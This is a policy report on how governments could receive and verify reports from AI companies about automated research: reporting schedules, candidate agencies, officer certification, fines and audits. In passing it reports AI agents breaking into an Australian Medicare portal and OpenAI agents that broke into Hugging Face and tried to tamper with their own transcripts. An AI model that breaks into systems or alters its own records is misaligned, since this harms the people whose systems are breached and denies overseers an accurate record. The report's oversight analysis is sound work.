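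Change reports have the advantage of becoming more frequent automatically when research speeds up. Suppose a company must file whenever its agents' total computing power has grown by 25% since the last report. If that computing power doubles every 122 days, the company files about nine times a year. If it doubles every 12.2 days, the company files about 93 times a year, and six such companies file 558 reports. Suppose the regulator has four analysts, who each take a week to read a report and together can read 176 a year. With 24 quarterly reports to read as well, the analysts would end the first year with about 400 unread filings, which would take them more than two years to clear and would add to the delay just as late filings do.

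A company could also report before it starts using a new model internally, which removes the delay for that event. Chan and colleagues go further and suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before internal deployment. Notices alone would be manageable. Three Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026, a rate of about nine a year. Six companies moving that fast would send about 54 notices a year.

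Waiting for approval would delay companies much more than reporting would. Anthropic gave itself 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview before using it widely inside the company, according to Charnock and colleagues. A 30-day wait like the one for drug trials would take up much of the time between models. It would also give a company a reason to describe each new model as an update to an old one. False alarms would be common, since many new models would turn out to change very little.

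Developers can't say in an advance notice how much work the model will end up doing. Advance notice also might not have helped Australia, because the agent that broke into the portal was still in training and evaluation. A better trigger might be the first time a model gets a risky permission, such as live internet access or the ability to change training code. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and gives models stored copies of web pages instead.

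**Reporting periods could also shorten as automation rises.** The law might require quarterly reports at first, monthly reports once the doubling time of some agreed measure falls below 90 days, and weekly reports once it falls below 30, with a shorter filing lag at each step. ARI's blueprint would allow this, because it leaves filing deadlines to the regulator and permits stricter duties for a company based on examination findings, but it gives no schedule. Congress or the regulator would need to write the steps in advance, because a rule that takes a year to make would come too late if research sped up quickly.

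Officials would have to estimate the doubling time from the reports themselves, so one odd quarter or a new way of counting could put a company on monthly reports for no good reason. Requiring two fast quarters in a row would prevent most of these false alarms but would add 91 days to the response. Companies would also have a reason to keep the agreed measure just below the threshold for monthly reports. Monthly reports would add work when their staff were busiest, although much of each report could be a table that software fills in.

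The fastest option is **a standing data feed**, in which the company's systems automatically send the regulator a few figures every day. None of the schemes in the table includes one. A feed might cover the computing hours used by research agents, the number of unreviewed changes to the training pipeline, and how long the monitors were down. The reporting delay for those figures would fall to about a day.

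The feed would have to be narrow. If six companies each sent every transcript that their monitors flagged, at Anthropic's rate of some 100,000 a week, no regulator could keep up. Even if each company sent only five figures a day, the regulator would receive nearly 11,000 a year. If one in a hundred crossed an alarm threshold by chance, the regulator would have to investigate about 110 false alarms. If there were also 12 real changes that year, about nine out of ten alarms would be false, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

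A live feed would also be valuable to spies and competitors, and its numbers would come without an explanation. A jump in agents' computing hours could mean that AI had taken over a new stage of research, or that one experiment was stuck in a loop. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, could find out which within hours, but only a few companies have agreed to have them.

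At the pace Anthropic described in June 2026, quarterly reports, change reports within four business days and short notices before risky new permissions would probably be enough. They would cost relatively little, and six companies would send perhaps 150 filings a year. The regulator should also set up a small data feed now and treat its alarms as reasons to call the company, since it would take months to learn which alarms to trust. If research became ten times faster, written change reports would be the first thing to drop, because nobody would have time to read them.

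## Which government body should receive the reports

Fast reporting helps only if the recipient can understand the report and act on it. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach sat unread in a public inbox for a day and a half and took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. In the United States, competing bills would send AI companies' reports to different agencies, none of which is an easy choice to receive figures on automated research.

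Suppose Larkmoor reports that expert review of changes to its training pipeline has fallen from 88% to 54%. A recipient would need five things to make good use of that figure:

1. **Technical skill.** Staff must see why the fall matters and know what to ask next. They may also have to read records of what agents did. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, warns that checking only an agent's final result can miss a serious mistake along the way.
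2. **Secure handling.** The filing would help a rival or a foreign spy, and perhaps a misbehaving model.
3. **Power to ask further questions and punish.** Larkmoor must have to answer them, and must lose something if it refuses or lies.
4. **Independence.** The people reading the filing shouldn't suffer for finding bad news, whether because a political superior wants quiet or because their agency also promotes the industry.
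5. **A route to someone who can act.** A worried analyst needs a quick way to reach an official with the authority to do something.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had expertise and legal power and could keep information confidential, but they took far too long to reach decisions. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the regulator was less independent because it gave too much weight to the operator's costs. A government body with enough funding can fix a shortage of expertise within a few years, but independence is much harder to add later.

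### The testing centre in the Commerce Department

CAISI has the most relevant experience. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It has dealt with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden years. OpenAI has praised its testing and lobbied the administration to preserve it. OpenAI's support is some evidence of CAISI's skill, although a company has obvious reasons to like an agency that can't fine it or compel it to answer.

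The centre gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press. Larkmoor spends $10 million on R&D in about 29 hours. The Institute for Progress wants the centre to have at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, and cites another think tank's call for $50 million to $100 million. At the institute's proposed ratio of funding to staff, $10 million would pay for about 22 people, roughly as many as the Federal Reserve assigned to Silicon Valley Bank alone.

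CAISI also exists only because the executive branch created it, so a president could abolish it without Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Later that month, a House Science panel advanced an Obernolte bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The draft released with Trahan would have the centre write voluntary guidelines, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress, which would not give it any more power to make Larkmoor answer questions, though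 the centre would be harder to abolish.

CAISI's biggest weakness is now its lack of independence. In April 2026 the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the president's new executive order on AI security. The centre continued to test models for the government. By August, members of Congress were asking why the public reports had stopped.

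In November the Associated Press found that the centre still wasn't publishing. Its replacement director had resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute was acting director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

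Both could be right, because the change gives CAISI a better route to someone who can act but makes it less independent. IFP itself wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. But a line set out in law would let staff send a warning and leave a record of it, whereas if the line is informal, outsiders cannot tell whether staff are warning the White House or taking instructions from it. This matters even more for confidential reports than for tests, because independent evaluators can retest a released model if they doubt the government's results, but outsiders could not read Larkmoor's filing.

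### Three federal agencies with more power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which proposed requiring quarterly reports on AI in 2024, can already use the Defense Production Act's authority to survey companies and its confidentiality clause. BIS staff know more about chips and exports than about how an AI company divides work between people and AI agents, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is also in the Commerce Department, could help them interpret the reports.

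BIS's export work raises concern about its independence. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. They also relay a New York Times account of a smuggling investigation into Megaspeed, a data-centre company that buys from Nvidia. Commerce agents worked on the case for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and it then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and in November it added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies. Because the same department makes export decisions worth billions to the AI industry, a company seeking a favourable decision might wonder how an alarming filing on its AI research would affect the outcome, though none of this shows that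 BIS would mishandle such reports.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, is much better at keeping secrets. On 10 November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would give the NSA a central role. As MeriTalk describes the bill, the Commerce Department would write the rules with the NSA and others. A developer would give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber and weapons abilities and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

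Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about clearances, but the bill would do little for reports on automated research. Its reviews test for dangerous abilities, not how much research a model is doing, and are mainly meant to catch problems before models reach users. Larkmoor has no users, so it might never have to send the NSA anything unless the rules treated internal use as deployment.

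An intelligence agency's secrecy also makes it hard for the public to judge its work. As a civilian body, CAISI could share findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts quoted by Hindustan Times doubted this would continue if security agencies took more control. If the NSA read Larkmoor's filing and did nothing, the public might not learn of it for decades. The NSA may also be a poor judge of restraint, because it wants capable AI for its own work. IFP suggests giving the NSA a supporting role, in which it would supply CAISI with data on how models perform in NSA operations and help companies secure their systems.

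The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094, would have the FTC work with Commerce Department and White House science officials to set disclosure requirements for the largest models. Representative Don Beyer, the lead Democratic sponsor, told Bloomberg Government (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026) that companies shouldn't have to give away their "secret sauce" but should show how they train and test models. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September four senators, Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, proposed a separate measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

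H.R. 8094 deals with public disclosure, which suits the FTC better than confidential reporting would. The agency's lawyers know how to sue companies for misleading people, but they probably couldn't judge whether a 54% review rate was dangerous. A company might also be less candid with an agency that could oppose its next merger. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, said companies might be wary of FTC rules as the agency faces criticism that it has become politicised. The FTC could sensibly compare a company's public statements with its confidential filings.

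### State and European offices

The California and New York offices that receive quarterly summaries don't answer to the president, so a change in federal policy can't stop them from reading the summaries. New York's office is more likely to become a serious recipient because it has wider powers and can draw on colleagues in the Department of Financial Services who examine banks and insurers. But states can't easily check a filing against classified intelligence, and they have little hope of leading a national response.

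Congress could also take this role away from the states. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would override state laws on frontier model development. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act, and the new version would override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

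The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from these developers, evaluate their models itself, and restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Larkmoor has no turnover, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, about what it spends on R&D in two days.

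The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act than any American recipient has now, but it is unsettled how far the Act covers models used only inside the company. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but it can't stop a research programme in California. An American company would also hesitate to send its most sensitive figures to a foreign government trying to build up its own AI industry, and the US government might object.

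| Recipient | Technical skill | Secure handling | Power to ask and punish | Independence | Route to someone who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Good, but with very few staff | Some experience with unreleased models | None; testing is voluntary | Weak since 2026 | Informal, to the White House |
| BIS | Better on chips than on AI research | Strong secrecy clause, but it planned to take notifications by email | Can demand answers; $10,000 maximum fine | Also decides on chip exports | Commerce Secretary |
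| NSA | Strong on cyber | Very strong | Would review models under the November bill | Answers to the president and wants AI for itself | Defense Secretary and president |
| FTC | Strong on law, probably weak on AI research | Used to companies' secrets | Strong against deception | Disputed | Its own lawyers and the courts |
| California | Unproven | Confidential by law | Few duties once a summary arrives | Free of the president | Governor and legislature, though unclear for summaries |
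| New York | New office in an experienced regulator | Confidential by law | Can write further reporting rules | Free of the president | State officials and other governments |
| EU AI Office | Growing | Confidential by law | Strong, if the Act applies | Free of Washington, but Europe promotes its own AI | Can act only on the European market |

Some members of Congress would rather create a new body. Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until it was fully staffed, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a National AI Charter Authority, modelled on bank licensing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that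 charter fees would fund it. This would protect it from budget cuts but make it depend on money from the companies it supervised. A new body could have the power to stop a company's work, which no American recipient has today, but its staff would have no experience with such reports when the first, and perhaps most important, ones arrived.

### Splitting the job

No existing agency passes all five tests, so a good design would probably divide the work, most importantly by having one body read the reports and another punish companies. At present, a company can show CAISI a flawed model and expect advice on fixing it. If CAISI could also fine the company, lawyers would vet every answer, engineers would volunteer less, and the company might leave the voluntary testing agreements. The company would still have to file reports by law, but officials would lose the informal explanations they need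 to understand the figures.

CAISI could therefore read the filings and question companies, while another office dealt with companies that lied or refused to answer. Companies would know that CAISI might pass evidence to that office, so the law should limit what CAISI can share, perhaps to evidence of deliberate false statements, refusals to answer and immediate danger. IFP also suggests that CAISI sign contracts with AI companies, for example to subsidise computing power for their safety teams. That fits less well with reviewing their reports, because CAISI would have a stake in finding that the safety work it paid for went well.

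Two bills differ on who would make the final decision. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. This would give some protection against a secretary who wanted to hurt a disfavoured company, but if the secretary chose not to go to court, no other federal agency could suspend the model.

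Sending reports to several recipients reduces this danger, provided that they really make separate decisions. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a company's figures in a given year and a 50% chance of ignoring a worrying filing. (Both figures are invented.)

| Recipients | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance that all ignore the filing |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 50% |
| Two that decide independently | About 4% | 25% |
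| Three that all follow the same White House instruction | About 6% | 50% |

Sending copies to CAISI, BIS and the NSA would create more places where the filing could leak and might not add a second opinion, because all three answer to the president. It would be better to send the filing to one federal agency and one recipient outside the executive branch. This needn't add to the companies' paperwork if every recipient accepts the same form. If each of the seven offices in the earlier table required its own form, six companies reporting quarterly would have to prepare 168 filings a year instead of 24.

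### A copy for Congress

Congress is the obvious second recipient. It doesn't answer to the president, it can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and it can change the law if a filing shows the law is too weak. But it can't order Larkmoor to stop, and it has little expertise of its own. Congress lost its in-house technology advisers in 1995, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for bringing them back.

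It is also unclear who in Congress would read a report. The House sent Gottheimer's bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, and Casar's to the Oversight Committee, while the Science Committee worked on Obernolte's bill about CAISI. A report on agents altering a training pipeline could plausibly fall under any of these four committees. Senator Ben Ray Luján made a similar argument in September when he asked for a Senate select committee, a special panel for one subject. He wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Ruben Gallego had made the same request two weeks earlier.

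In November, the Center for American Progress proposed a joint select committee of Congress aimed directly at automated research. Its paper, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, argues that the threat is serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Because a joint committee has members from both chambers, companies could file once and answer one set of questions.

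The main attraction of a joint committee is that the president can't veto it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the two chambers can create the committee by a resolution that doesn't go to the president. But he could veto a law requiring companies to file reports. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract supermajorities, but overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By Lau and colleagues' seat counts, that would require at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted in favour. In the meantime, a committee with subpoena power could demand figures, but it would get them one request at a time, and a company could fight each subpoena for months, so this would be a poor substitute for regular reporting.

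Proposals for a new congressional committee on AI have powerful opponents. Senator John Hickenlooper revived the select-committee proposal in November, and Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee. But WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Commerce chairman, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense." Some incoming House committee leaders, wanting to protect their own jurisdiction, have lobbied against a select panel. On 1 December Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer over Van Hollen as their leader, and Schumer hasn't said whether he supports a new committee.

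A fair argument against the committee is that earlier working groups and special committees on AI produced road maps and basic proposals but no major laws, as Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* points out. A committee that could only hold hearings might do the same. A committee would be more useful if it had the right to receive confidential filings, employed technical staff with security clearances, and had to question the agency about each serious case. Luján's letter didn't specify the committee's membership or exact powers.

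House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. One of its chairs, George Whitesides, co-sponsored the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. After an AI incident, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts to find out the cause and inform the rest of Congress. That could help in a crisis, but a caucus is an informal group and can't compel anyone to answer.

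### The Super Intelligence Force

Reports would reach someone who can act fastest if they went to the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also serves on it. If Larkmoor lost control of its agents, Clayton and Michael could reach the president within hours and call on the intelligence agencies.

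The force would still be a bad place to keep the reports. Trump has said that its purpose is to keep the United States dominant in AI, so a filing that suggested slowing down would conflict with its mission. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the two appointments show the administration treating model safety as a national security matter that needs discretion and secrecy. The next president could also dissolve the force, which might leave nobody responsible for its files. The force would be better suited to receiving urgent warnings from CAISI, with copies sent to Congress so that the warnings can't disappear.

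### Sharing with other agencies and allies

Other agencies will sometimes need information from the reports, whichever agency receives them. IFP would make CAISI the central hub, which would send analyses of biological risks to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cyber risks to the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and financial risks to the Treasury. The hub could usually share its conclusions without the underlying figures. The Treasury might need to know that an AI company's agents could disrupt payment systems, but it wouldn't need to know how the company divides its computing budget.

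The same approach would work with allies. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes cooperate on guidelines for automated research and ways to verify that companies follow them. The British institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, so it could help CAISI interpret a new measure or repeat a doubtful test without needing to know which company prompted the question.

Reports of incidents that cross borders need to be shared faster and in more detail. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach to a US agency within 72 hours of recording it, and the agency had been required to warn Australia within another 72 hours, the Australians would have heard by 18 August 2026 instead of 10 September. The agency would need legal permission to send that warning, and BIS probably would not have had it under the Defense Production Act without a finding by the president.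 A new law should let the agency that receives the report warn an affected government directly, and should name the office abroad that will receive the warning, so that it doesn't end up in another public inbox.

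## Making companies' own reports accurate

An agency with skilled staff and real powers will still make bad decisions if the figures it receives are wrong. Suppose people and agents made 5,000 changes to Larkmoor's training pipeline last quarter. Human experts reviewed 2,700 of them, or 54%, but the company's filing gives the share as 84%. This could have happened in any of three ways:

- Larkmoor lied. An executive saw the true figure and replaced it.
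- Larkmoor chose a flattering definition. It labelled 1,800 unreviewed changes "minor", left them out and reported 2,700 out of 3,200.
- Larkmoor didn't know. Its agents made those 1,800 changes with a tool that keeps no log, so everyone at the company believed the total was 3,200.

The threat of prison might have stopped the executive, but it can't help a company count changes it never recorded.

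| Tool | Lying | Flattering definitions | Not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions set by the regulator | No help | Strong | No help |
| Certification by an officer | Strong | Weak, unless the officer also certifies the method | Some help, if the officer also certifies the record systems |
| False-statement law | Strong, if prosecutors can prove knowledge | Weak if the company states its definition | No help |
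| Fines | Depends on their size | Only if the rules fix the definition | Only if the law punishes carelessness |
| Record-keeping duties | Make a lie easier to prove | Let officials recount | Strong, if the records are complete |
| Audits and examinations | Strong, if the auditor is independent | Strong | Strong, if the auditor tests the record systems |
| Whistleblower protection | Strong | Some help | Weak, because staff can't report what nobody has noticed |
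| Embedded evaluators | Strong, if they can report freely | Strong | Some help |

Flattering definitions are the easiest problem to fix. The regulator can define "change" and "review" itself, and require companies to file the raw counts and the number of changes they excluded. An official who saw that Larkmoor had excluded 1,800 changes would know to ask about them.

### An officer's signature

A certification is a statement, signed by a named officer, that a report is accurate. The officer is personally liable if they know it is false. The best-known version comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify that, as far as they know, each quarterly and annual report contains no materially untrue or misleading statement and presents the company's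 finances fairly. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures for producing and checking the numbers, and must tell the auditors about serious weaknesses in them.

Section 906 requires a second certification. An officer who signs it knowing that the report doesn't comply faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

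The statement about controls would be the most useful part for AI companies because it addresses errors that officers don't know about. An officer who had to vouch for Larkmoor's logs would have a personal reason to ask whether every tool kept one. Many chief executives ask the managers below them to sign similar statements, which gives those managers a reason to ask too.

Studies of certification have had mixed results. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) examined the summer of 2002, when the stock market regulator ordered the heads of large companies to swear to their accounts, and found that share prices hardly reacted to which of them had certified. Hirtle (2006) looked only at bank holding companies and found that their share prices rose on certification. She suggested that the signatures reassured investors because banks are hard to assess from outside. AI companies are even harder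 to assess, so a signature might matter more there. But both studies measured what investors believed, not whether the accounts became more accurate.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) came closer to measuring accuracy. They found that after the Act, managers relied less on accounting estimates to make profits look better and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. The Act changed many things at once, so this doesn't isolate the effect of certification, but it suggests how Larkmoor might respond if its officers were no longer willing to misstate the review rate. They could have experts approve thousands of trivial changes in seconds, which would raise the actual review rate without improving safety.

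Convictions are also hard to win. Richard Scrushy, who had run the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an officer to sign the summaries of internal-use risk. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would have each company name an officer responsible for its safety framework, but it doesn't mention a signature on the quarterly figures. A law that required signatures should require them from the chief executive and the head of research, rather than the finance chief, who wouldn't know whether anyone had read the code.

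### False-statement law

A false federal filing could be a crime even without certification. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code sets a prison term of up to five years for anyone who, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement or conceals a material fact by a trick or scheme. The statement needn't be under oath or legally required, so a lie to CAISI during a voluntary test could qualify. Prosecutors used this law against the engineers who misled the nuclear regulator about Davis-Besse.

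But prosecutors have to prove that the person knew the statement was false. Courts can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, but carelessness isn't enough. If Larkmoor's agents used an unlogged tool and nobody suspected it, nobody committed a crime. The law also does little to prevent flattering definitions. An executive who writes that experts reviewed "84% of changes other than minor ones" has told the truth, while one who knows about the exclusion and writes only "84% of changes" may have lied, which is another reason to make companies state their definitions.

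Section 1001 generally doesn't cover a summary that a company sends only to a state office, but California and New York ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. California's ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", according to AGORA's copy of SB 53, and the New York State Senate's text has the same exception. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the exception among the changes that narrowed SB 53.

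Even with the exception, the states' standard is stricter than the federal one, because an honest belief must also be reasonable. A company that never checked whether its agents' tools kept logs could lose the argument that its belief was reasonable. The attorney general would first have to show that the review rate concerned catastrophic risk, which is plausible for changes to a training pipeline but less so for most other measures of automation.

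### How large a fine would have to be

| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million |
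| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion |

The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The European fine can apply to a company that intentionally or negligently answers a Commission request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so it can cover some companies that didn't know their answers were faulty.

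American lawmakers considered much larger fines. California's legislature cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with a computing cost of $500 million, those fines could have reached $50 million and $150 million.

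SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its duty to report incidents apply to every frontier developer. But the penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to large developers. Larkmoor, which has no revenue, could mislead the state or hide an incident without risking this fine. New York's penalty clause has the same wording.

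A company that cares only about money will misreport if

G > p × F

where G is what it gains by misreporting, p is the chance that someone catches it, and F is the fine. The calculation below assumes that the company has $40 billion in annual revenue and a 20% chance of getting caught. It also assumes one violation, the maximum fine every time, and no other cost, such as lost customers or prison. The company keeps its gain even if caught, and treats a 20% chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $200,000.

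If misreporting has a 20% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $200,000, which the company takes in about every three minutes. If an honest filing would delay a new model by a month and cost $100 million in profit, the company would save 500 times the expected fine by lying. Better detection wouldn't remove this incentive, because a company certain to be caught would still pay only $1 million, or about 13 minutes of revenue.

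If the fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion, and the chance of detection is 20%, the expected cost of lying is $240 million. Lying to save $100 million no longer pays, but lying to avoid a three-month delay that would cost $300 million still pays unless the chance of detection rises above 25%.

Some of these assumptions overstate the expected cost of false reporting, since regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. A fine of a tenth of the European cap would have an expected cost of only $24 million. Other assumptions may make the cost look too low, because each false quarterly filing might count as a separate violation. In New York, four of them could bring $10 million in fines. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost would be $2 million, or 26 minutes of revenue. A scandal could also cost a company far more than the fine if customers left or a government cancelled its contracts.

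For federal crimes, courts can also impose a fine of up to twice the offender's gain. The fine scales with the offence but isn't enough on its own. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most 40% of the gain, so the fine would have to exceed five times the gain to make lying unprofitable. This is a good argument for certification, because the officer who signs the filing risks years in prison for a lie, while the company receives most of the profit.

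### Records and examinations

An examiner can recount Larkmoor's reviews only if the records still exist. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted material for five years, but only when they have redacted a document they published. It doesn't require them to keep the logs behind a confidential summary. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois has a similar five-year rule and also requires the summaries in companies' transparency reports to be machine-readable, to make claims about models easier for others to verify.

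Companies should also store logs where research agents can't alter or delete them. Chan and colleagues note that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

With good records, a check can be fairly small. If an examiner picked 200 of Larkmoor's 5,000 changes at random, about 108 would have had an expert review. A true rate of 84% would have produced about 168, and chance could hardly explain so large a difference. The check would catch both the lie and the flattering definition. But if the examiner drew the sample from a log that omitted 1,800 changes, the check would confirm the wrong figure. To find the missing changes, the examiner would have to compare versions of the pipeline's code for differences with no entry in the log. Invoices from outside cloud providers could similarly help check computing figures, though not for a company that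 owns its data centres.

A for-cause examination is an inspection of a company's records and systems prompted by a specific doubt. Under ARI's plan, an incident or a whistleblower's report could prompt one. SB 53 doesn't give OES the power to conduct these examinations, so California's attorney general would have to rely on general powers of investigation.

For-cause examinations would miss a company that lies carefully enough to avoid suspicion. Random checks would fix this. If each quarterly filing had a 20% chance of being checked, a company that lied in all four would have a 59% chance of at least one check that year. Six companies would need only about five checks a year in total.

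### Audits, and who chooses the auditor

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and assesses its internal compliance controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. The law also requires screening for conflicts of interest and covers publication of the audit report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

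Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes it as an examination of "model risks and mitigations", which sounds broader than a compliance check. If Skadden's narrower description is right, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed every procedure in its framework without assessing whether those procedures were any good. The law also refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but hardly at all for AI safety. Unless Illinois requires figures on automated research, auditors will have none to check.

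An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Another California measure, AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would create a register of AI auditors at a state agency and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. The register could help expose bad auditors, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to hire an auditor from it.

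The bigger problem with Illinois's audit is that the company hires the auditor, who may then hesitate to upset a client. Good experimental evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

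Gujarat's ordinary audit system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. In these ordinary audits, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard, and suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit.

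For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors more.

Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

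The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme readings, so those plants risked the most from an honest audit. Better information helped because the regulator was willing to punish the worst offenders, so a US agency that received accurate figures on automated research but couldn't act on them probably wouldn't get the same result.

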